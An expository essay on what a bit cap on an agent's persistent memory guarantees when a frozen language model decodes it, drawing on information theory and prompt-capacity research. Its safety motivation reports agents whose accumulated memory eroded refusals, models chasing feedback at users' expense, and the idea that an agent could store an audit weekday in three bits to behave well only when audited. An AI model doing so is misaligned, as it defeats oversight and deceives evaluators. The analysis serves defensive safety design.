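# What a bit limit on stored state guarantees when a large fixed model decodes it

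## The set-up: a frozen model, a small store and a bit limit

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as running code or sending email. What the model does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. The weights normally don't change after release, yet many agents seem to remember their users from one week to the next. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's model Claude relies on software that keeps facts about the user in a separate database, which the model consults as it would an attached file. The article compares Claude to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes tattooed on his body.

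An agent of this kind has a very large frozen model, which does not change during use, and a store, which holds the data the agent keeps from one session to the next. The store can be tiny. If a designer caps it at k bits, everything the agent carries forward from its experience has to fit into those k bits. Ordinary software can enforce this limit by counting bits, but it is much harder to work out what the limit guarantees, because how much a few bits convey can vary greatly depending on what decodes them.

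### One session after another

A session is one run of the agent between resets. In the simplest version it goes like this:

1. The software opens an empty context window, the model's working memory, and copies the current note into it. The note is whatever the store contains at that moment, either readable text or an arbitrary string of bits.
2. A new input arrives, for instance a user's request or a bug report.
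3. The model works on the task inside the window. It reasons in text, calls tools, opens files and looks at the results.
4. Before the session ends, the model writes a new note. The software measures the note and refuses anything longer than k bits.
5. The software erases the context window and every scratch file. Only the new note survives, and the next session begins at step 1 with the same weights.

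The limit applies only at step 4. In step 3 the model may have thousands of times more room. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) uses small models such as Llama 3.2 1B, which accepts 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, or roughly two million bits. A bit limit on the store therefore restricts only what can be carried from one session to the next, and leaves the agent as capable within a session as before.

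### Why anyone would limit the store

A developer usually trains a model, tests it and then deploys it. The test results describe the deployed system only as long as it stays the same. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses how learning after release causes this problem. Freezing an agent's weights does not fully solve it, because the agent's memory can still change. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* defines a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment, whether to its weights or to its memory.

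There is some evidence that memory alone can make an agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of real software problems and summarise its successful strategies as it went, without changing the model's weights. Before the three rounds, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the accumulated strategies in its context window, it refused 54.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

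In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues gave several leading models short histories of past cases and the feedback each had received. In more than 60% of the cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had scored well, at the expense of the user or the business. For example, a service agent might offer refunds that no customer had asked for. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows that models are susceptible, but not how often the problem would arise by itself.

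Other writers worry about problems that build up over time. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that errors accumulate when an agent rewrites its own memory, whereas a bad lookup in a fixed database spoils one answer. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises the possibility that a model instance with bad values could pass them to later instances through long-term memory, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists shared memory banks as one way an agent's goals could change after deployment. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, adds the risk of deception, because an agent that keeps up a false story over weeks has to remember what it did and what it told people.

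Most proposed remedies concern who may write to memory and who may read it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. DeChant proposes that users should be able to interpret memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. None of these four principles concerns size. But Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes a security tool that screens every read and write and does flag entries of unusual size.

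A hard cap is cruder than any of these measures, which is much of its appeal. Software can count bits without understanding them, so the cap holds even if the note is in a private code and the agent is trying to get round it. A person can also read a small note. The cap does not limit the number of rewrites, so an agent with a 1,000-bit store can still change its note every hour for a year. Redwood Research has separately examined the hypothesis that an aligned system will generally drift out of alignment after enough successive changes to its weights or memory.

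Such a cap seems to limit an agent to learning very little. An agent with 1,000 bits cannot hold a customer database, even after a million sessions. But a few bits may still have a large effect when a capable model decodes them. One of DeChant's fears is that an agent might learn when safety audits take place and behave well only then. If the audits always fall on the same weekday, the agent only needs to store which of the seven days it is, which takes less than three bits. It doesn't need to store what an audit is or how to behave during one, because the frozen model's weights already encode that.

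### Limits that deployed agents already have

Some agents in current use come close to the cycle above. Hermes Agent keeps two memory files, one of 2,200 characters for its own notes and one of 1,375 characters for facts about the user. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the software loads both files at the start of a session as a fixed snapshot. It saves edits to disk at once but adds them to the model's starting instructions only in the next session. A write that would exceed the limit returns an error, and the agent has to shorten or delete something before it tries again. Nous Research says the limits keep the memory focused and the prompt short.

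The agent's store extends beyond these 3,575 characters, though. A user can raise the limits in a settings file, and the agent can search a database of all its past sessions, which has no size limit. Similarly, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that Claude Code, a coding agent, starts by loading only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index file, whichever comes first. The rest stays on disk, and the agent can open further memory files whenever it needs them. OpenHands' *Persistent Memory* describes the same pattern, with an index of about 6,000 characters and daily logs that the agent reads on demand. These designs cap what the model sees first. A true k-bit store would also have to cap or remove everything the agent can look up later, including any place outside the agent where it could leave data for itself.

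### From characters to bits

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, a 0 or a 1. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight items takes three. The number of bits that fit into 3,575 characters therefore depends on how many different characters the software accepts, and a character limit is only a loose bit limit unless the alphabet is also fixed. Scheibner and colleagues used an alphabet of 93 characters: capital and small letters, digits, punctuation and common symbols. Each carries at most about 6.5 bits, which makes about 23,400 bits for the two Hermes files. Computers normally store plain English at 8 bits a character, which makes 28,600. Unicode, the standard that covers the world's scripts, has room for over a million characters at about 20 bits each. If the software accepted them all, 3,575 characters could hold around 72,000 bits.

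The limit can also be calculated from tokens. One of the models in the study by Scheibner and colleagues has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so each token can carry at most log₂(100,278), or about 16.6 bits. Nous Research estimates that its two files contain about 1,300 tokens. At 16.6 bits per token, the limit is about 21,600 bits, close to the figure for the 93-character alphabet.

Text reaches these ceilings only if every character or token is equally likely to come next, which never happens in English. The **information content** of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p), so an outcome with one chance in 1,024 carries 10 bits and a certain outcome carries none. **Entropy** is the average information content, H = Σ p log₂(1/p). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

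Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and used their guesses to estimate the entropy of printed English at about 1 bit per letter. The maximum for 26 letters and a space is 4.8 bits. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of people in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. They ran Llama-3.3-70B over 925 short stories from Reddit and recorded the probability it gave to each actual next token. The average information content was 3.7 bits per token, less than a quarter of 16.6. At three or four characters per token, this is about 1 bit per character, which agrees with Shannon's estimate.

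No single number of bits per character is right for all English text. Scheibner and colleagues found that the number of bits needed per character of ordinary web text was still falling after 10,000 characters of context, and that poetry needed more bits per character than web text or Wikipedia. Prose written by a model seems to be about as predictable as prose written by people. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) puts GPT-5's prose at 0.74 bits per character and human prose at 0.77, using a statistical method without a language model.

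| Agent | Stated limit | Raw size, at 8 bits a character | As ordinary English, at about 1 bit a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 3,575 characters | 28,600 bits | about 3,600 bits |
| OpenHands | about 6,000 characters | about 48,000 bits | about 6,000 bits |
| Claude Code | 25 kilobytes | about 200,000 bits | about 25,000 bits |

A guarantee must use the raw size, because the last column only estimates how much information an ordinary English note contains. An agent need not write ordinary English, and one short of space has good reason to write something denser.

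### What a note is worth to its reader

Entropy measures how much information a note could hold, while **mutual information** measures how much it holds about a particular thing. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the average drop in uncertainty about Y once X is known. Suppose Y is the roll of a fair die and the note X records only whether it was odd or even. The note reduces the uncertainty from log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, to log₂ 3, about 1.6, so it carries one bit about the roll. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2010) gives the standard result that no processing of X can raise this number. The frozen model, however capable, therefore cannot determine the exact roll from this note. A k-bit note never carries more than k bits about anything, which makes precise the intuition that little can be learned from a small store.

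Mutual information does not depend on how complex the selected object is. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that a source that sends one of only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however complex the messages are. They measure single objects by **description length**. Given a decoder D, which is any rule that turns strings of bits into objects, the description length of x is the length of the shortest string y for which D(y) = x. A decoder with the full texts of *Hamlet* and *War and Peace* built in can produce either from one bit.

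**Kolmogorov complexity**, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed general-purpose computer print x and stop. A row of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones can be described in about 55 bits, since a program can state the number and the instruction to repeat. A record of 1,000 fair coin tosses nearly always needs about 1,000 bits, because it has no pattern to exploit. The conditional form, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest such program when the computer also receives y as input. If x is the record of tosses and y is a file that contains it, K(x|y) is close to zero. No algorithm can compute K in general, so these quantities are more useful for reasoning than for measurement.

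Switching from one programming language to another changes K(x) by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, so textbooks often treat the choice of computer as a detail. With a frozen model the constant is enormous, because a translator from notes that this model can act on to programs for a bare computer would have to include the model. Even Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has 1.23 billion weights, or about 20 billion bits at 16 bits each. A store of 28,600 bits is negligible by comparison. A behaviour can have a K of billions of bits but a K of only a few dozen bits given the frozen model, which makes precise the intuition that a capable reader may need only short instructions.

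The whole system then fits on one line:

behaviour = D(note, input)

The decoder D consists of the frozen model, its fixed software and, in some set-ups, parts of the outside world. For a fixed note, D gives the probabilities of all possible outputs for every possible input. This complete rule is the behaviour, and a single answer is one sample from it. The output includes the note for the next session, so D also governs how the store changes. With D fixed, k bits can select among at most 2^k behaviours.

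An example entry in the Hermes documentation shows what the store must hold and what D supplies. It records that a staging server, a machine for trying out software before release, accepts remote logins on port 2222 instead of the usual 22. The server's numerical address takes at most 32 bits and the port number 16. D cannot derive either, so both have to be in the note. D supplies the knowledge of how to log in to a server, what to do there and how to recover when something fails, so none of that takes up room in the store.

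## The counting bound and its exact scope

The bound of 2^k behaviours has a short proof, but it depends on three premises. The developer fixes the decoder D before the agent writes its note, only the note passes from earlier sessions to later ones, and the note is a string of k bits.

There are 2^k strings of k bits. With D fixed, each string yields exactly one behaviour, though different strings may yield the same one. There are therefore at most 2^k possible behaviours, whatever happened in the earlier sessions and however the agent chose its note.

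If the software also accepts shorter notes, the count becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1, so the length of a note can convey almost one extra bit. Limits in tokens need a similar correction. Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, model an agent's memory as a state of limited size passed from one step to the next. They calculate that a memory of up to B tokens, from a vocabulary of V tokens, holds at most (B + 1) log₂ V bits. For the two Hermes files, at about 1,300 tokens, the "+ 1" adds about 17 bits to a total of 21,600.

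The first premise is easy to break by accident. If an engineer reads last month's logs and adds a few lines based on them to the agent's permanent instructions, D then contains facts from those sessions, and the size of the store no longer limits what the agent has carried over.

Rewriting the note many times does not loosen the bound. After any number of sessions, the agent is still in one of 2^k states. The next note is part of the output, so the current note and D together determine the probabilities of everything the agent will do in response to any future series of inputs, including how it will rewrite the note.

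### Random outputs and random notes

Language models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute. This doesn't increase the count, because a behaviour already includes those probabilities. A random seed that persists between sessions doesn't affect the count either if the developer drew it before the first session, since it is then part of D. A seed that the agent can influence is part of the store.

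The agent might also choose its note at random. Before the coin toss, its future behaviour is a mixture of two behaviours, and infinitely many mixtures are possible. *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, by Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, proves that this randomness cannot make up for a store that is too small. Suppose a one-bit note has to preserve the answers to two yes/no questions. Each of the two possible notes gives a probability of answering yes to the first question and a probability of answering yes to the second, so each note is a point in a square. Choosing between the notes at random can only reach points on the straight line that joins them. To be right more than half the time on both questions, the agent needs a point inside the quarter of the square that corresponds to the true pair of answers. A straight line crosses the interior of at most three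 of the four quarters, so for at least one pair of answers the agent is right at most half the time on one of the questions.

### What later behaviour can reveal about the past

The bound has a second form, which concerns information about the past. Let P be a complete record of the earlier sessions, N the note, X the later inputs and Y the later outputs. Suppose that X is a list of questions that somebody drew up in advance. Then

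I(P; Y | X) ≤ I(P; N | X) ≤ H(N) ≤ k.

The first step holds because, once the inputs are known, the past can affect the outputs only through the note, and processing the note cannot add information about the past. The other two steps hold because a k-bit note carries at most k bits about anything. An observer who knows all the later questions and sees all the answers therefore learns at most k bits about the past. If later inputs respond to the agent's outputs, as a user's replies do, the limit applies to the running total of what each new output reveals about the past beyond all the inputs and outputs before it. That total is still at most k bits.

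The limit applies to the average information conveyed, so a rare value can exceed it. For example, an agent might set a one-bit store to 1 only if a one-in-a-million event has happened. A 1 then conveys log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits of information. But the bit is almost always 0, so the average is far below one bit.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a model's weights, tracing random facts into the training data and then into the weights. It argues that the capacity available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the raw size of the weights, partly because structured knowledge takes up much of the weights' capacity. Similarly, the size of a store sets only an upper limit on how much it holds about any one subject.

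### Ten thousand facts in a thousand bits

Suppose a store of 1,000 bits has to reproduce 10,000 arbitrary yes/no facts, such as a random label for each of 10,000 account numbers. There are 2^10,000 possible tables of labels. The store selects among at most 2^1,000 behaviours, each of which reproduces at most one table perfectly. Perfect recall is therefore possible for at most a 2^−9,000 share of all tables, which is less than 10^−2,709. If the outputs are random, the chance of perfectly recalling a randomly drawn table has the same upper limit.

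Partial recall is much easier. The agent could store the first 1,000 labels and guess the other 9,000, and it would average 5,500 correct answers, or 55%. It does better if it divides the labels into 1,000 groups of ten and stores the more common label in each group. *Random Access Codes* (Kondo, Sato and colleagues, 2026) confirms that a majority vote gives the best average accuracy from a single bit, and its formula gives 62.3% for groups of ten.

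The agent can do better still by encoding all the labels together. Imagine that D contains 2^1,000 reference tables, spread as evenly as possible among all the tables there could be. The agent finds the reference table that has the fewest disagreements with the true one and stores its number. How few disagreements can it count on? For N facts, roughly 2^(N·h(e)) tables differ from a given table in a share e of their entries or fewer, where

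h(e) = e log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) log₂(1/(1 − e)).

This is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The 2^k reference tables and their surroundings cover at most 2^k × 2^(N·h(e)) tables between them. To cover nearly all 2^N tables, k + N·h(e) has to be at least about N. The smallest possible error therefore satisfies

1 − h(e) = k/N.

Here k/N is 0.1, so h(e) is 0.9 and e is about 0.316. The best average accuracy is about 68%.

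Ambainis and colleagues used mutual information to prove that this limit holds for any method of writing or reading the note, random or not. They also constructed a code that needs at most 7 log₂ N bits more than the limit, or about 93 extra bits for 10,000 facts. With 1,000 bits in total, the code gives at least 67% accuracy on every individual fact, so the agent doesn't have to give up accuracy on some facts to get others right.

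| Average accuracy on 10,000 random yes/no facts | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 70 |
| 60% | about 290 |
| 68% | about 1,000 |
| 90% | about 5,300 |
| 99% | about 9,200 |

The agent that stored 1,000 labels and guessed the rest used over ten times as many bits as its 55% accuracy requires. At the other end of the table, a cleverer encoding would save little, since 99% accuracy requires nearly as many bits as storing every label.

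The calculation assumes that D is already given the account each label belongs to. In *The Cost of Compression*, Wang, Xu and Guo (2026) prove a similar limit for questions with any number of possible answers and work out how many more bits are needed without this assumption. If the agent has seen only 1,000 of the 10,000 labels, scattered at random, and must also record which accounts they belong to, their formula adds about 4,680 bits, more than four times the space the labels themselves take up.

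The bound also depends on the facts being arbitrary. Wang and colleagues consider the case where one basic fact determines several others by rules the decoder knows. If 1,000 basic facts settled all 10,000 answers, a 1,000-bit note could reproduce the whole table. Reasoning by D reduces the number of facts the agent has to store, but the limit still applies to those that remain.

Current models may fall far short of these ceilings when they write notes for themselves. Guo and Guo gave Qwen2.5-14B a log of events that granted or withdrew permissions. The model kept a ledger of current permissions, which it rewrote every 16 events within a limit of 256 tokens. After 256 events, its answers from the ledger were no better than chance. The final ledgers used only 171 of the 256 tokens allowed. The model had dropped entries it treated as inactive, and the ledger mentioned the permission in question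 in 8 of 80 cases.

### Theorems about transformers

The proof of the counting bound doesn't depend on how D works internally. Several recent papers derive related limits from the internal structure of transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. In these papers, a prompt, meaning whatever precedes the input, serves as the note.

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. Experimenters can instead feed in vectors of their choice, which together are called a soft prompt. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) assume that every number in these vectors lies between −r and r, and that the model cannot distinguish values closer together than its numerical precision, ε. Each number can then take at most about 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values. A prompt of m vectors contains dm numbers,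 so there are at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinguishable prompts. If the model always picks the most probable next token, each prompt leads to one output, so there are at most that many different outputs.

This is the counting bound with k = dm log₂(1 + 2r/ε). For Llama 3.2 1B, Meyer and colleagues' constants give about 33,500 bits per vector, compared with 17 bits for an ordinary token. There are V^n possible sequences of n tokens, so the longest length at which every sequence might be reachable grows linearly with m. Beyond that length, each additional token divides the upper bound on the share of sequences that are reachable by V. Random sampling does not help much, because a sequence that no prompt can produce without it never has more than a 50% chance under any sampling method.

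To test the theory, Meyer and colleagues froze the weights of models from the Pythia, Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families, with 160 million to 3 billion weights each. They optimised soft prompts of one to five vectors until the model reproduced a target text exactly or 3,000 steps had passed. The targets were passages from books and strings of random tokens. For a given number of vectors, the method nearly always succeeded up to a certain target length and then failed abruptly. This critical length grew almost exactly linearly with the number of vectors. It was greater for book passages than for random strings, presumably because the model can already predict part of a book.

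The theoretical limit on the length gained per vector was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured gain, depending on the model. After accounting for which vectors the models use and how unevenly these lead to different tokens, the limit was 4.6 to 10.8 times that gain. Some of the remaining gap may come from the search, since 3,000 optimisation steps can miss a prompt that exists.

A store of ordinary text has a much tighter limit than a soft prompt. There are V^m notes of m tokens, so they cannot encode all V^n sequences of any greater length n. An agent with room for 100 tokens can't carry over every possible string of 101 tokens from the same vocabulary, although it may carry over a novel that D already contains.

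*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) examines how many input-output pairs one soft prompt can make a given transformer reproduce, which is closer to behaviour as a whole than reproducing a single text. The number grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt, and past that point the reachable share of all possible sets of outputs shrinks exponentially. The paper also proves a ceiling that applies however long the prompt is. An agent with a capped store will usually reach its cap before that ceiling.

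### Why short instructions can still have large effects

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts made of ordinary tokens. It measures success by the loss on a particular answer, ln(1/p), where p is the model's probability of producing exactly that text. One prompt can give a loss of α or less to at most e^α answers, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. There are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for any model and any question, some long answers have a high loss whichever short prompt precedes the question.

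Their other main result sounds more damaging. For any given transformer, a prompt that is short enough compared with the answer barely changes the average loss per token. Attention draws on all the preceding text, so as the answer grows, the prompt makes up a smaller share of that text and has less influence on the next token.

Yet a one-line instruction often improves a model's work, because success depends on the total loss, and a tiny change in the average loss per token can add up to a large change in the total. Suppose a proof takes 10,000 tokens, and the model begins with the right method once in 1,000 attempts and then finishes correctly 80% of the time. A short instruction that names the method raises the success rate from 0.08% to 80%. The total loss on a correct proof falls by ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which is only 0.0007 per token. Yu and colleagues note in an appendix that a fall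 of δ in the total loss can multiply the probability of an answer by as much as e^δ. The instruction in this example supplies about ten bits, which is log₂(1/p), where p = 1/1,000 is the chance that the model starts with the right method unprompted.

The counting result also allows such effects. It concerns one exact text, but a user will accept any correct proof, and there may be a vast number of those. It also covers all possible answers, most of which are gibberish.

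Yu and colleagues tried out their theory on 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, with four models. Adding "Please provide a strict proof step by step" left the number of solved problems exactly the same for every model. Hints about a tenth as long as the solution, which the researchers had condensed from the solution itself, helped a great deal:

| Model | No prompt | Generic instruction | Hint from the solution |
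|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 12 | 12 | 42 |
| Qwen-14B | 19 | 19 | 72 |
| LLaMA-70B | 30 | 30 | 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59 | 59 | 84 |

This is weak evidence against short prompts in general. The researchers tested only one generic instruction, a single sentence that contained nothing about any of the problems and that the models may well have been following already. The successful hints specified the method to use, as does the instruction in the example above.

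### What the bound leaves out

The number of behaviours a store can select does not affect how capable each one is. One bit can switch an agent between refusing all requests and doing expert work on any of them. All the expertise comes from D and would be there regardless of the store's size.

The bound also does not limit what an agent learns from its inputs within a session. If a user pastes the table of 10,000 labels into the context window, the agent can look up every label, even with an empty store. It can do so again the next day if somebody pastes in the table again. This is why the second form of the bound holds only "given the inputs".

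The last restriction concerns the order in which the decoder and the behaviour are chosen. If the developer fixes D first and someone then picks a behaviour at random from a very large set, k bits will almost certainly fail to reach it. But for any behaviour chosen in advance, a programmer can build a decoder that already contains it and produces it from one bit, as with the decoder that contains *Hamlet*. The two facts are compatible because a decoder with the table of labels built in holds all 10,000 bits itself.

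Theorems about prompting can seem to contradict one another for this reason. Yu and colleagues prove that, for suitable questions known in advance and answers up to a set length, one can build a transformer that gives any desired answers when given the right prompt. They also prove that for some sets of questions no transformer can do this if the answers may be of any length. Earlier papers also established that prompts can make a transformer do almost anything, but they used weights designed for that purpose. Such designs can be impractical. Meyer and colleagues (2025) calculate that one of them would need a prompt longer than 10^(10^640) to memorise two short input-output pairs.

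For a real agent, it matters what the people who built D knew when they built it. A model that finished training last year may contain a complete method for breaking into a server, but not a random password generated this morning.

A store of only 1,000 bits still allows about 10^301 behaviours. The bound shows that these are a negligible share of all conceivable behaviours, but it does not identify them. A developer worried about one particular behaviour therefore cannot rule it out by counting, and has to find out how D responds to the notes that fit in the store.

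## What a behaviour costs in bits

A note that makes a decoder D carry out a behaviour only has to supply what D would not have produced anyway. An ingenious plan can therefore need fewer bits than a meaningless string of digits. The number of bits needed is easiest to calculate for a decoder that uses its notes as random seeds.

### Choosing among random attempts

When a language model picks tokens at random, the randomness usually comes from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. If the software is reproducible, the same model, prompt and seed always produce the same output.

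Suppose an agent's fixed software starts each session by reading a number from the store and using it as the seed. The model then writes a plan in answer to a fixed prompt, such as "Write a plan for handling bug reports", and follows it for the rest of the session. In an earlier session, the agent tried seeds 1, 2, 3 and so on, tested the plans, and stored the first seed that gave a good one. It did not have to store the plan, because D can write it again from the seed.

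If a random seed gives a good plan with probability p, the agent tries 1/p seeds on average, and a number of that size takes about log₂(1/p) bits to write down. *Greedy Poisson Rejection Sampling* (2023) gives a formula for the entropy of this number:

log₂(1/p) + (1/p − 1) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

The second term is always below 1.45 bits. A store of fixed size needs a few spare bits, because the first seed that works may come late. A 40-bit number covers about 1.1 trillion seeds. If one plan in a trillion is good, there is a 33% chance that none of those seeds works. Three more bits reduce that chance to about 1 in 6,600.

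| Chance that D produces the behaviour in one attempt | Price |
|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 10 bits |
| One in a million | 20 bits |
| One in a trillion | 40 bits |
| One in 2^256 (a particular random 256-bit key) | 256 bits |

The key is only a record of 256 coin tosses, yet storing it takes more than six times as many bits as storing a plan that the model would write once in a trillion attempts. Nobody could find the key by trying seeds, but an agent that has seen it can write it down in the same 256 bits. The table gives only the length of the note, not the computation needed to find the right seed.

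The number of bits a behaviour needs also depends on the decoder. If a new model writes the one-in-a-trillion plan once in eight attempts, the plan needs 3 bits instead of 40, while the random key still needs 256. Each improvement in the frozen model therefore makes the same cap on the store less restrictive, at least for anything that depends on skill.

### Changing the odds

An agent may want to change how often D does various things, instead of fixing a single outcome. Let p(x) be the probability that D produces output x without a note, and q(x) the desired probability. The **Kullback–Leibler divergence**, or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two are:

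KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x)).

The KL divergence is zero if q and p are the same, and infinite if q includes an output that D never produces. If the only goal is for the model to always succeed, q keeps only the successful outputs and multiplies their probabilities by 1/p, where p now means D's original probability of success. The KL divergence is then log₂(1/p), the number of bits listed in the table.

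Smaller changes in behaviour take fewer bits. Suppose the model uses a certain method once in 1,000 attempts, and the agent's goal is to raise that to half the time. The KL divergence is ½ log₂(0.5/0.001) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 4 bits, compared with 10 bits for using the method every time. However, this is an average over long and short notes, and a capped store must have room for the long ones.

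Harsha, Jain and colleagues proved in *The Communication Complexity of Correlation* that a message of about this length is enough. A sender and a receiver share a list of random samples from p. The sender goes through the list in order until it accepts a sample, giving each one the highest chance of acceptance that keeps every output's total probability no higher than its probability under q. The sender then transmits the accepted sample's position, which takes at most KL + 2 log₂(KL + 1) bits on average, plus a constant, and the receiver looks up the sample at that position. No procedure that picks from such a list can average fewer than KL bits.

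In an agent, the earlier session is the sender and the next session is the receiver. The desired q depends on the agent's experience. If p is the average of q over the agent's possible experiences, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information I between the agent's past and its behaviour. The counting bound limits I to k bits, and Harsha and colleagues' theorem shows that a suitable decoder can nearly reach this limit.

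Later work reduced the overhead. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (Li and El Gamal, 2017) gave every possible output a random score known to both sides and had the sender choose the output with the best score after adjusting for q. The entropy of this choice is at most I + log₂(I + 1) + 4 bits. *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (Li, 2026) lowered the limit to I + log₂(I + 4) + 0.24 bits and proved that, for large I, almost no further improvement is possible in a formula that depends on I alone. For 1,000 bits of mutual information, the limit fell from about 1,014 bits to about 1,010. Writing the choice as a string of bits adds at most one more bit.

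These results depend on the shared list. Harsha and colleagues also show that without it, the number of bits needed can exceed any fixed multiple of the mutual information. A developer can provide the list with almost no overhead by building a random number generator with a fixed seed into D.

### A neural network stored as a list of numbers

Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, used shared randomness to store neural networks. Many different sets of weights make a network work about equally well, so the method doesn't need to record one exact set. They trained a distribution q over good weights and drew about 2^KL samples from a simple distribution p, where KL is the divergence of q from p in bits. They then picked one sample, favouring those that q makes more likely than p does, and stored only its number. The decoder runs the same random generator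 and takes the sample with that number.

The number of samples doubles with every additional bit, so this is impossible for a whole network at once. Havasi and colleagues therefore divided the weights into blocks and encoded each block in a small number of bits. For LeNet-5, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they used 20 bits per block, which requires about a million samples. After fixing one block, they adjusted the distribution of the remaining weights to make up for any poor choices.

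This reduced LeNet-5 from 1,720 kilobytes to 1.52, while its error rate rose from 0.7% to 0.96%. At 3.03 kilobytes, the error rate did not rise. The 1.52-kilobyte version is about 12,200 bits, less than half the raw size of the two Hermes memory files. Coding it in 20-bit blocks takes roughly 600 blocks and 640 million samples, whereas a single search over all 12,200 bits would need about 2^12,200 samples.

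The decoder in this experiment supplies the network's layout and a stream of random numbers but contains no information about digits, so reading digits takes thousands of bits. If the decoder is a current model that accepts images, the same skill takes a few bits or none, because the model can already read digits. A seed could also select a random change to the weights of an already capable model.

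### Long texts from a single vector

The number of bits needed to make a model reproduce a text should depend on how predictable the text is to that model. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tested this with frozen models and, like Meyer and colleagues, used soft prompts. They optimised a single vector for each text, for up to 5,000 steps, and counted the text as reproduced if the model predicted more than 99% of its tokens correctly, given the correct preceding tokens each time.

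Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages from books of up to 1,568 tokens, but sequences of random words only up to 792 tokens. To compare the two, the researchers also measured how many bits the vector took off the text's total information content, as calculated from the model's probabilities. By this measure, the difference almost disappeared:

| Model | Longest book passage | Longest random text | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random text |
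|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 tokens | 65 tokens | 396 | 501 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 tokens | 316 tokens | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 tokens | 460 tokens | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 tokens | 792 tokens | 4,866 | 4,541 |

For each model, one vector supplied a roughly constant number of bits, and the model's knowledge of language supplied the rest. The models perfectly reproduced texts whose information content was below that number. Familiarity with the passage made little difference, as fan fiction published after October 2024, too late to be in the models' training data, gave nearly the same results as old books.

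The vector consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, which is more than the text would take up as an ordinary file. The model gets fewer than 5,000 bits of useful information from it. All 65,536 bits count towards a hard cap on storage, so an agent short of space would do better with arithmetic coding, a standard compression method that turns a text of probability p into a string of about log₂(1/p) bits. In Kuratov and colleagues' comparison, arithmetic coding with the small Pythia-160M model shrank book passages by a factor of 6.8 and random words by a factor of 2.8. For text stored at 8 bits per character, a factor of 6.8 amounts to about 1.2 bits per character.

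The number of bits a behaviour needs can change even if the weights stay the same. In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) had frozen models produce a whole text in a single pass, instead of one token at a time. With two trained vectors, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 724 tokens of a book and 512 tokens of random words. For natural text, it often recovered only half as much information as two vectors did with ordinary generation. In a single pass, the model cannot use the words it has just written to predict the next ones, so the vectors have to supply information that D would otherwise supply.

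### Reproducing a text and having a skill

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a serious weakness in the 99% criterion. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first two tokens, and when the model continues from its own output, one early mistake disrupts everything after it. For texts of 1,568 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B got 99.96% of tokens right when it saw the correct preceding text, but only 40% when it generated freely. They then lengthened the target one token at a time and required perfect reproduction at every step. The average length was still 1,438 tokens, so the capacity remains large even when no errors are allowed.

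They also removed the upper layers of several models, briefly retrained the remaining layers, and measured the capacity again. Qwen3-8B could reproduce 119 tokens with one layer, 625 with eight and 774 with all 36. At the same number of layers, larger models generally reproduced more tokens. How much a vector of a given size can convey therefore depends on the network that decodes it, as one would expect if D contributes most of what is needed to reconstruct the text.

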